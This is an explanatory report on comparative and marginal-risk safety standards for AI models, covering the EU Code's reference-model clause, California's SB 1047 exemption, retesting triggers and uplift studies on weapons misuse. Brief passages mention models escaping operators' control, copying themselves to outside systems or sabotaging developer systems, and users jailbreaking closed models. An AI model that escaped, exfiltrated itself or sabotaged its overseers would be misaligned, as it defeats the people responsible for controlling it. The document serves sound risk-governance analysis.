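# Comparative and Incremental Safety Standards for AI Models

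## What does a comparative safety standard ask a developer to show?

Safety standards for AI models set the conditions a developer must meet before releasing a model. They appear in laws, industry codes and developers' own policies. This report covers standards for severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a hospital network, or escaping its operators' control. Under an **absolute standard**, the developer must show that the model's total risk is below an acceptable level. Under a **comparative standard**, the developer must show that the model is no riskier, or only slightly riskier, than a named baseline, such as the developer's previous model, the models competitors already sell, or the tools people had before modern AI.

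Regulators have approved generic drugs and medical devices by comparing them with existing products for decades, but the practice is recent in AI. Several developers use it in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they assess severe risks and when they require safeguards (measures that limit misuse, malfunction or theft of a model). The European Union's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also sets rules for when a developer may rely on a "reference model" that has already been assessed.

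### The vocabulary

In the widely used definitions of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), risk is the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a risk threshold is a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks. An absolute standard sets a threshold on total risk, which is the ordinary approach in risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes risk management as eliminating risk or reducing it to an acceptable level, with the criteria for "acceptable" set during planning, before the analysis starts.

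A comparative standard needs a **baseline**: the model, or the state of the world, with which the new model is compared. A baseline model that somebody has already assessed or accepted is called a reference model. **Marginal risk** is the risk with the new model minus the risk in the baseline. Bengio and colleagues define it more narrowly, as the extent to which releasing a model "counterfactually increases risk beyond that already posed by existing models or other technologies". "Counterfactually" means that the world with the release is compared with the same world without it, so a rise in cyberattacks that would have happened anyway does not count against the model.

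Whether a model meets a comparative safety standard can depend on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four baselines in use or under discussion: a human doing the same task, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a world in which nobody uses language models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' policies and found that developers are not consistent about which baseline they mean.

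The last term is the **margin**, the largest increase in risk that still counts as "no worse". The margin can be zero, but many standards tolerate a small increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating any such increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For example, if heart attacks killed 100,000 people a year and shark attacks killed 10, a 5% rise would mean 5,000 more deaths from heart attacks and, on average, half a death more from shark attacks.

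### Why developers and regulators like comparison

An absolute standard is very hard to meet with evidence because some of the harms at issue have never happened and the rest are rare. If the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe were 1 in 100 per year, there would still be about an 82% chance of going twenty years without one. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 per year, that figure would be 98%. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to distinguish between these two levels of risk, and AI developers have a much shorter record to draw on. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that catastrophic outcomes are rare, depend on context and have too little empirical grounding, but that comparisons can be meaningful even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities.

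Evaluators can sometimes measure the difference a model makes by experiment. They give a laboratory task to two groups of volunteers, only one of which can use the new model, and count each group's successes. The gap between the groups is the model's **uplift**, meaning how much it improves a person's success at a harmful task over the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that such studies typically use internet search as the baseline.

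Comparing a new model with an old one removes only part of the need to estimate absolute harm. The yearly harm from one kind of misuse is *N* × *p* × *H*, where *N* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* the damage from a success. Nobody has good figures for *N* or *H*, but if a new model leaves both unchanged, an evaluator can tell which model is worse by comparing their values of *p*. That is enough when the margin is zero. Showing that the new model is only *slightly* worse, however, requires *N* and *H*, because the increase in harm is *N* × *H* × (new *p* − old *p*). A rise in success from 2% to 3% adds one success every ten years if there are 10 attempts a year, and ten successes every year if there are 1,000. A developer could avoid the problem by stating the margin as a percentage of the baseline, but the heart attack example shows the danger of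 doing that.

Comparison may also be useful where harms are common but nobody has recorded the right answers. In *MARIA*, a framework from the Australian research group CSIRO's Data61, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out that the correct outcome of a decision may be unknowable, may emerge only years later, may cost too much to establish, or may be something the responsible organisation would rather not collect. Their example is an office that grades grant applications. Two people score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if the weighted totals differ by more than, say, a full point. The office wants to replace one of the two scorers with a language model. It has no record of which past scores were correct, so Chen and colleagues propose comparing the two arrangements on things a computer can measure, such as how consistently each one scores the same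 application. They applied only the first two of the framework's four phases to this case. The example suggests that comparison is workable for routine decisions, but it is weak evidence about severe risks, because a bad score on a grant application does far less harm than a catastrophe.

The main objection to comparative standards is that they don't account for total risk. A model that adds one unit of risk meets the same standard whether the world already carries two units or ninety.

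### The argument behind every comparative standard

To get from "about the same as that" to "acceptable", a developer has to rely on an argument with three premises:

1. The reference is acceptable.
2. The new model's risk exceeds the reference's risk by no more than the margin.
3. The comparison covers every way in which the new model can do harm.

If all three premises hold, the new model is acceptable or nearly so. Call the highest acceptable risk *A*, the reference's risk *R* and the margin *m*. The second and third premises together establish that the new model's risk is at most *R* + *m*, which is at most *A* only if *R* is at least *m* below *A*. With a limit of 10, an acceptable reference at 9.5 and a margin of 1, a model at 10.5 could be approved. Either the reference's risk must be at least *m* below the limit, or whoever sets the standard must be willing to defend the margin as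 acceptable in its own right.

If the reference is not acceptable, a developer can meet a comparative standard and still be unacceptably unsafe. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, or about 11% over a year. The laboratory then learns of another that is just as careless. Each is "no worse" than the other, so a regulator who took either as the reference would have to approve both.

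This is hard to rule out for AI models because developers seldom state what they consider acceptable in a form others can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it examined below 25% on defining risk tolerances that outside parties can verify. The scores apply to documents, and a model may be safe even if its developer never wrote down a usable limit, but outsiders cannot confirm that it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people usually accept existing systems because those systems have not caused a major failure or because nothing better is available, and rarely because anyone has measured the risk. The lack of major failures is some evidence that an office procedure used for thirty years is safe, but it is very little evidence for a model released six months ago, at least where rare harms are concerned.

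If the new model exceeds the margin, the comparative argument no longer supports approval, but the model isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, if the risk limit is 10, the reference model is at 2 and the margin is 1, a new model at 4 fails the comparison but is still well under the limit. Its developer then has to argue directly that the total risk is acceptable, which the comparison was meant to make unnecessary.

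A comparison that misses a way of doing harm can show no difference where there is a large one. Suppose the old and new models each carry 4 units of risk on everything the evaluators test. The new model can also work unattended for hours at a time, which the old one could not, and this adds 3 units of risk through a route that nobody tested. The measured difference is 0, but the real difference is 3. Chen and colleagues treat risk as a list of separate quantities, including safety, security, privacy and fairness, and count one system as better than another only if it is no worse on any selected item and strictly better on at least one. Mixed results make the two systems incomparable. This is a sensible guard against trading a gain in one place for a loss in another, but a loss on an item that nobody selected cannot make the systems incomparable.

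The comparison covers how people use the model as well as what it can do. If a new model gives harmful advice at the same rate per conversation as the old one but has ten times as many conversations, it does ten times as much harm.

### Replacing a model and adding one

"Marginal risk" can refer to two different claims, and a model can satisfy one but not the other. A **replacement claim** is that the new model is no riskier than the one it replaces. An **addition claim** is that adding the new model to those already available increases the total risk only a little. Chen and colleagues define marginal risk in the first sense, as the change in risk when a new system replaces an existing one, while Bengio and colleagues define it in the second.

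Here is a replacement claim with invented numbers. A chatbot has a million users and gives seriously harmful medical advice 40 times a year. Its successor, with the same users, would do so 41 times, and the margin is 2. If the developer switches off the old chatbot and moves everyone across, harm rises by one case a year, which is within the margin, so the claim holds. Now suppose that the developer leaves the old chatbot running with its million users, and the new one attracts a million people who had used neither. The comparison between the two models is still 41 against 40, but the yearly total is 81 because the new chatbot has not replaced the old one. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and run, always face this risk because, as Bengio and colleagues stress, nobody can recall weights after release.

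For an addition claim, suppose that 100 people a year use publicly available models to try to break into hospital networks, and that 10 succeed with the best model available. A new model would let 11 succeed. If the same 100 people switch to it, its release adds one break-in a year, even though all 11 successful attackers used it. A margin of 2 would allow that increase. But the increase stays this small only if the new model attracts no new attackers. If it is better known, and 30 more people attempt break-ins because of it, the expected number of break-ins is 130 × 11%, or about 14, so the release adds 4. Williams and colleagues list attackers' prior knowledge of the other model among the conditions for misuse risk to stay level, but they consider this condition questionable.

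How safe a new model looks can depend on what it is compared with, so a reader should ask which claim the developer is making. Suppose the developer's old model allows 2 successes in 100 attempts, while a competitor's model and the developer's new model each allow 10. The new model allows five times as many successes as the one it replaces, but it may add no risk to a market that already contains the competitor's model.

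A claim that a new model adds little risk is most plausible for misuse, where an attacker can swap one tool for another. Williams and colleagues expect accidents, by contrast, to grow with the number of people exposed. For loss of control, they note that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping its operators, a second such model could double the probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* observes that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in the usual sense, because without AI there is nothing to lose control of. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* prefers marginal risk for dangers that AI worsens, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that AI creates. Measured against a world without AI, the marginal risk of losing control is the total risk, so the comparative standard becomes an absolute one.

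The risk a developer adds can look small when other developers are already building dangerous systems, because they already make catastrophe likely. A commenter under *marginal risk is bs* works through a deliberately oversimplified case. Each developer has an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then, and whichever system arrives first decides the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three. The third developer therefore adds less than three percentage points, while a lone developer would have added 72. A standard that allowed three points of added risk would let the third developer go ahead but would stop the first.

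## Which AI rules accept a comparison in place of a full assessment?

The EU Code accepts a comparison in place of some of its duties. Developers sign the Code voluntarily as a way of complying with the AI Act, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. The Code's chapter on severe risks, reproduced in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers report on these models to the European AI Office.

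The Code's default standard is absolute. Before releasing a model, a developer must identify its systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If they are not, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the process. Every assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

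Some of these duties do not apply if the developer can show that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Appendix 2 of the chapter sets conditions for both terms, and these conditions roughly match the three premises of a comparative argument.

### Which models can serve as a reference

A model can be a safe reference for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

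1. Either it was on the EU market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or its developer has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report.
2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference's risks are unacceptable.

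The market-date route accepts models that never went through the Code's assessment. The experts who chaired the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. Each meets the first condition by date alone, so the only check on its safety is the absence of reasonable grounds for concern. The route becomes less useful over time because it helps only new models that are about as capable as a mid-2025 model or less capable.

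The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, and about any other model for which it holds all the information needed to run the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters. A competitor's model that customers can reach only through a paid interface will rarely qualify. This favours established developers, because a company training its first large model may be confident that the model is weaker than o3 but can't use o3 as a reference without inside knowledge of it.

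### When a new model counts as similarly safe

The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk. The new model must meet three further conditions:

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the risk to come about.
2. The new model's scores on light-weight benchmarks, both for general capabilities and for capabilities specific to the risk, are all lower than or equal to the reference's, within a negligible margin of error.
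3. There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The condition about foreseen scenarios covers changes that benchmark scores may not show. Suppose the old and new models score equally well on virology questions, but only the new one can operate laboratory equipment. The new model could then contribute to an attack in a way that the old one could not. The developer would have to notice this while listing the new model's risks, which it must do before claiming the status.

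One higher score is enough to break the benchmark condition, but the Code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk. It gives no figure for "minor" and its glossary does not define "material", so each developer has to decide what these words mean and defend its decision to the AI Office. Benchmark results can also mislead. If a developer trained the old model on the test questions, that model's score is too high, and a more capable successor could appear to be its equal.

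A further requirement is a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and for gaps in what the developer knows about the reference. By contrast, the margin in a comparative standard permits a small increase in risk. Suppose the reference scores 60 on a cyberattack benchmark and a developer's measurements can be off by 3 points. A comparative standard with a margin of 2 would let the new model score up to 62, while a safety margin of 3 would require it to score 57 or less.

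That second rule makes more sense if the safety margin is meant to grow with the developer's uncertainty. A developer comparing two versions of its own model, with the same tests and safeguards, would then need very little margin. Applied mechanically, the rule would be absurd, because an exact copy of the reference would score about 60 and fail. The text does not make clear which reading is correct.

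The wording seems to stop a developer from chaining comparisons, showing that model B is similar to A, C to B, and D to C, with a small increase in risk each time. Unless B was on the market before the chapter, it can serve as a reference only after the full assessment, and the Code treats a similarly safe model as one that has skipped parts of that assessment. On this reading, C and D must both be compared with A or another model that has been fully assessed.

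### What the status saves

A model with the status is free of five duties:

| Duty | Where it stands in the Code | When the relief applies |
|---|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model | Appendix 3.5 | For each risk on which the model has the status |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release | Measure 3.5 | For each risk on which the model has the status |
| Send the AI Office an updated report every six months | Measure 7.6 | If the model has the status for every identified risk |
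| Publish a summary of the report on the model | Measure 10.2 | If the model has the status |
| Publish a summary of the safety framework | Measure 10.2 | If all the developer's models have the status |

The developer must still identify the model's risks, run its own evaluations and decide whether the risks are acceptable. The report it sends the AI Office before release must now explain how the reference model and the new model each meet their conditions. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, expects a developer that has demonstrated the safety of its largest model to have "very few specific things to do" on the smaller ones. Developers and the AI Office may come to treat the clause this way, but the text grants only the reliefs in the table.

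The relief from outside evaluation is the most significant. For most risks and methods, the Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for an evaluation team to design, run and analyse its tests. Evaluators also need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Skipping outside evaluation saves a developer weeks of work before a launch, but it also means that the evidence for "similarly safe" comes from the developer's own tests, so mistakes in those tests are less likely to be found. Developers of other models may also proceed without outside evaluators if they search early and can't find qualified ones, but they must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

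### A large and a small model from one family

Campos explains the clause using Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, which are large, medium and small models that a developer might train and release together. The following example uses two models and invented scores out of 100.

The developer first fully assesses the large model, with outside evaluators for all four specified risks. It finds the risks acceptable and sends its report to the AI Office, so the large model can serve as a reference. The developer then runs light-weight benchmarks on the small model and lists the ways that model could cause harm.

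| Test | Large model | Small model | New kind of scenario? | Similarly safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 82 | 65 | | |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 60 | 44 | No | Yes |
| Loss of control | 38 | 30 | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | 55 | 41 | No | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 47 | Yes | No |

The small model is weaker on every test but twenty times cheaper to run. The developer foresees that someone could use it to hold millions of personalised conversations before an election, which would be too expensive with the large model. The small model therefore fails the comparison on manipulation and needs outside evaluators for that risk, but not for the other three.

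The exemption from six-monthly updates makes no difference to the small model, because the Code requires those updates only for models that are among the developer's most capable on the market. It matters more for a new large model that roughly matches its predecessor. The rule on public summaries does not make clear whether the status has to hold for every risk, so a cautious developer would publish a summary.

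Campos makes the relief depend on the developer applying similar safeguards to the smaller models. Suppose the large model answers 10 of every 1,000 requests for help with a biological weapon, while the small model has a weaker filter and answers 500. The small model's answers are worse, but an attacker is fifty times as likely to get one. Because of this known difference in safeguards, the small model could lose its status for biological weapons despite its lower benchmark score.

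The AI Office must also have received the large model's report before that model can be a reference. Developers may normally deliver a report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they send an interim report straight away. If a developer used this option for the large model and released both models on the same day, the AI Office would not yet have the reference model's full report.

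### When a reference loses its status

A reference model can lose its status if new evidence gives reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable, for example if researchers find a reliable way around its safeguards. Developers then have six months to compare each model that relied on it with another safe reference. Otherwise, they must complete all the work they had skipped, including any outside evaluation.

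Six months is a long time if the smaller models share the flaw, as models from one family often do. Other parts of the Code can require a developer to act sooner. It must restrict or withdraw a model whenever it determines this is necessary to keep the risks acceptable. It must also update its report on a model if a serious incident involving a "similar model" materially undermines the case for the model's safety. The glossary counts reference models and the models compared with them as similar. The six months are therefore for completing the missing assessment work, and do not entitle a developer to keep selling a model it has found to be dangerous.

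### Who checks the comparison

Developers decide for themselves whether a model is similarly safe. The Code does not require the AI Office to agree before release, although the Office receives the justification with the report. If a developer uses the 15-day delay, the interim report must include the overall case for safety but not the detailed justification for the "similarly safe" status, so the Office might not see that justification until three weeks after the model's release.

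The public may not see the comparison. A developer that relies on the status for a model does not have to publish a summary of its report, which could have shown which reference the developer chose and by how much the scores differed. The EU also treats information sent to the AI Office as confidential. It is therefore hard for anyone outside the Office to know how often developers use the clause, or whether the Office has ever rejected a comparison.

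Some signs suggest that developers are expected to use such comparisons. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example safety framework that draws mainly on the EU Code and includes a section on similarly safe or safer models. Anyone may copy the template, but METR cautioned that it may not fully comply with the Code. In August 2025, Campos said he expected the AI Office to phase in its demands, with significant effects by mid-2026. He also said that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had signed the Code, and that Meta had not.

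The clause may become more important as more models cross the Act's computing threshold. The chairs drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 developers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or add other criteria. If the Commission does neither, comparison will be one of the few ways to focus full assessments on the most capable models.

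### Relief from security duties

The Code uses a much looser comparison for security (protection against theft, leaks and sabotage). A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Otherwise, Commitment 6 requires developers to protect the model against insiders and against outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and a million euros to spend. Campos calls this "a very big endeavor" for companies that have paid little attention to security.

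The exemption is based on the idea that stealing a model adds little risk if a better one is free to download, because the thief gains little. This is a reasonable argument about misuse, and it doesn't depend on the downloadable model being safe. The Code therefore doesn't require anyone to have assessed that model or found it acceptable. The exemption also has no safety margin and doesn't require a separate comparison for each risk.

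The lack of a risk-by-risk comparison could matter. Suppose a downloadable model scores 75 on general capability and 30 on biology, while a company's unreleased model scores 70 and 60. The unreleased model is inferior on general capability, but a thief planning a biological attack would much rather have it. A careful reader would take "inferior" to mean inferior in every relevant capability, which would deny the exemption here, but the Code does not state this explicitly.

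The argument also applies better to theft than to sabotage. The security measures include isolating a model so that it can't copy itself to outside systems, and checking training data for signs of tampering. A weaker model with access to its developer's systems could still damage them, even if stronger models are available to download.

One release can lift these duties from many developers. If the best downloadable model scores 60, a company whose model scores 70 must protect it. Once someone publishes a model that scores 75, the company's model is exempt, although it has not changed. Because nobody can recall published parameters, the exemption is unlikely to be reversed. The company must still meet its other duties, including adding safeguards against misuse.

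### When a developer must test again

Rules can also use a comparison, usually with the last version the developer fully tested, to decide when a model needs a new assessment. The EU Code requires developers to run light tests throughout a model's life at points they choose in advance, such as when training reaches a given amount of compute. A developer must repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its case for safety. Such changes can include further training, new tools, or more computing power for each answer. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model.

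A developer must also repeat the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. Similarly safe models are exempt, as are models whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, and models that the developer will surpass with a more capable one in less than a month.

In 2025, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required comprehensive testing of a model only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have received it. A model met this standard if its gain on automated tests was equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It also met the standard if six months' worth of better fine-tuning and other techniques for drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

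Because the policy compared each model with the last one Anthropic had comprehensively tested, small improvements accumulated toward the fourfold trigger. If two successive models each improved by the equivalent of a threefold increase, the second would be nine times ahead of the last comprehensively tested model and would need the full set of tests. Had the policy compared each model with its immediate predecessor, Anthropic could have kept making threefold improvements without ever reaching the trigger.

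### California's abandoned exemption

An early version of a California bill, SB 1047, went further than the EU Code and would have let a comparison replace nearly all of a developer's duties. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power and took more than 10^26 operations to train. The 5 June 2024 version (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024) offered these models a "limited duty exemption" if the developer provided reasonable assurance that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included enabling mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage.

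A developer could meet this test before training began by comparing the new model with an existing one. It had to determine that the new model's general capability would be no greater than that of either a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a model that already had an exemption. The developer then certified its reasons under penalty of perjury. The exemption removed the requirements for cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol.

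Exemptions could therefore form a chain, with model C exempt because of B and B exempt because of A. Each model had to be no more capable than the one before it, so capability could not increase along the chain if the comparisons were accurate. But if A had a dangerous ability that its developer had overlooked, B and C could have the same ability and still be exempt. The bill protected a developer that made a good-faith mistake, provided that it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the full requirements. Unlike the EU Code's six-month rule, this provision applied to the developer's own error and did not address other models that had relied on the exemption.

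The timing drew the most criticism. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, called it confusing to ask developers to judge a model before it exists. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which described a "perpetual catch-22" in which developers had to train a model to learn whether it qualified for an exemption, but could not train it until they knew. The Chamber was right that capabilities are hard to predict, but it overstated the catch-22. A developer without an exemption could still train a model if it adopted the protections first, and the bill allowed for an exemption at a later stage.

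The committee's other objection was that the bill treated models above the computing threshold as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. This is less convincing, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. In the same analysis, the committee accepted that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless", and that testing them rigorously might make no sense once much larger models existed. Its answer was to let a state agency adjust the threshold from 2027. That would have changed the threshold for all developers at once, whereas the exemption let each developer make a case for its own model.

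The committee's amendments removed the exemption. The next version of the bill is dated 20 June 2024 (LegiScan, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). Under the amended bill, developers would assess every covered model after training and could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Brookings reports that the final amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", an older and better-established legal standard that probably demands less.

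The committee's version kept one comparison. The June bill had counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a non-exempt covered model. The committee thought this excluded too much, because the maker of an autonomous robot that stabbed people might escape the law by arguing that a person could have done the same with a knife. It proposed a narrower exception for harms that result from information a model provides, if that information is already publicly accessible. The committee admitted that this was imperfect, since the information might be online only because another advanced AI had produced it.

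None of these provisions took effect, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Foley & Lardner (2024) report that he raised concerns about which models the bill covered.

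## How do developers measure the risk a new model adds?

Most rules leave the measuring to developers, who mainly either run uplift studies with human volunteers or compare the model's test scores with those of other models. Uplift studies come closer to measuring the real harm but can take months. Test scores are quicker to get, though a model that answers questions well may not be much help to someone working in a laboratory.

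### The steps of a marginal-risk analysis

Much of the early work on marginal risk was about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that researchers disagreed about the dangers of these models partly because each study covered a different part of the question. They proposed six steps for analysing any one kind of misuse:

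1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to that risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

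Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six of them incomplete. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence for the fourth step. For example, a researcher might show that an open model gives accurate information about potential pandemic pathogens, but the same information may already be on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the studies could not show an increase in risk on their own, not that they were wrong. An incomplete study also does not rule out an increase.

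They also worked through two examples. They judged that the new models added little risk of attackers finding software security flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. Fake sexual images of real people were also an old problem, and a single Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 of them. But they judged the added risk considerable, because open image models let people without technical skills make such images of a specific person, and many could run on a phone. The finding on security flaws assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, so it may not hold for models much stronger than those of early 2024.

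The US government used the same idea that summer. An executive order had asked the Commerce Department to study open-weight models, and one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), wrote the resulting report. *Background*, a chapter of that report, sets three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. The risk must be greater than that from closed models, from other technologies such as search engines, and from open models already released.

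The executive summary of NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concludes that the evidence could neither justify restricting open weights nor rule out future restrictions. It recommends monitoring, among other things, how long open models take to match the best closed ones. The agency's test for intervening, quoted in Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models*, is whether marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits.

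NTIA acknowledged a timing problem with this approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they may find evidence that a model is too dangerous to release only after its weights have been released and can't be recalled.

Under NTIA's definition, an open model that helps attackers as much as an existing closed one does adds no marginal risk. But the agency cautioned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another, and that the risks of both need managing.

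It is also hard to say how much risk releasing a model's weights adds compared with keeping them private. Users can jailbreak closed models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards, and NTIA said it was unclear how that risk compared with the risk of modifying an open model. Two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still called the added risk of open models unclear.

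### How uplift studies work

Uplift studies can supply the evidence that Kapoor and colleagues found missing. Researchers who study human performance use "uplift" for any improvement, whether or not the task is harmful. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends describing each trial by its AI system, the outcome it measures, its participants and the alternative used for comparison.

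For example, an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For biology, volunteers had to have passed at least one relevant college-level course but not finished a degree in the subject. Those without the model could use an ordinary search engine.

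The volunteers worked in three groups. The first planned an attack without the model on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. The second group never used the model, and the third used it from the start. This design separates the model's help with writing a plan from its help with improving one. Specialists then graded each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which group had produced it.

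Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter. The specialists sometimes rated instructions in plans made with the model's help as equal to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. An evaluator who looked only at the quality of the instructions could therefore have overestimated how much the model added. However, grading plans cannot test the skills needed to carry them out.

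Companies do not always state how much uplift would be too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a framework whose thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks depend on "material uplift", a term the framework does not define. Without a definition, even a perfect measurement of uplift might not show whether a model had crossed one of these thresholds.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that studies also test the model working alone. This shows whether the volunteers contribute anything or only pass on the model's answers, and it can reveal that they are using the model badly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that models working alone often did better than novices using them. In such cases, the novices' results understate what a more skilled user could achieve.

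Vaccaro and colleagues propose reporting uplift as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. If 4 of 100 people succeed with internet access alone and 12 of 100 with the model, the ratio is 3. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a sign that the model has made a new group of people dangerous.

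Small samples make that sign unreliable. If 3% of people could do a task unaided, a group of 20 would have about a 54% chance of no successes. Like a percentage, the ratio does not show how many successes the model adds.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest randomised trial of whether language models help novices with complex laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience and assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet only, with language models blocked. Everyone worked without human guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

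The five tasks represented steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main outcome was completing three of them: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

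Four of the 77 people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but none of these differences was significant across all participants either.

These results do not rule out that the models added risk. Only nine people completed the main outcome, and two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of its 6.6% baseline or raising it to about 17%.

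The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the internet group's success rate was 6.6%. At that rate, they calculated, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%.

After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers decided to combine the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that the models helped at all was 85.5%. The group using language models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

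These results are good evidence against very large uplift for these novices and these models. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect a safety study might want to detect, and Hong and colleagues' interval lies well below that. But the trial gives little reassurance to a regulator who would worry about a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing whether an effect falls within limits chosen in advance, because "no significant difference" can just mean the study was too small.

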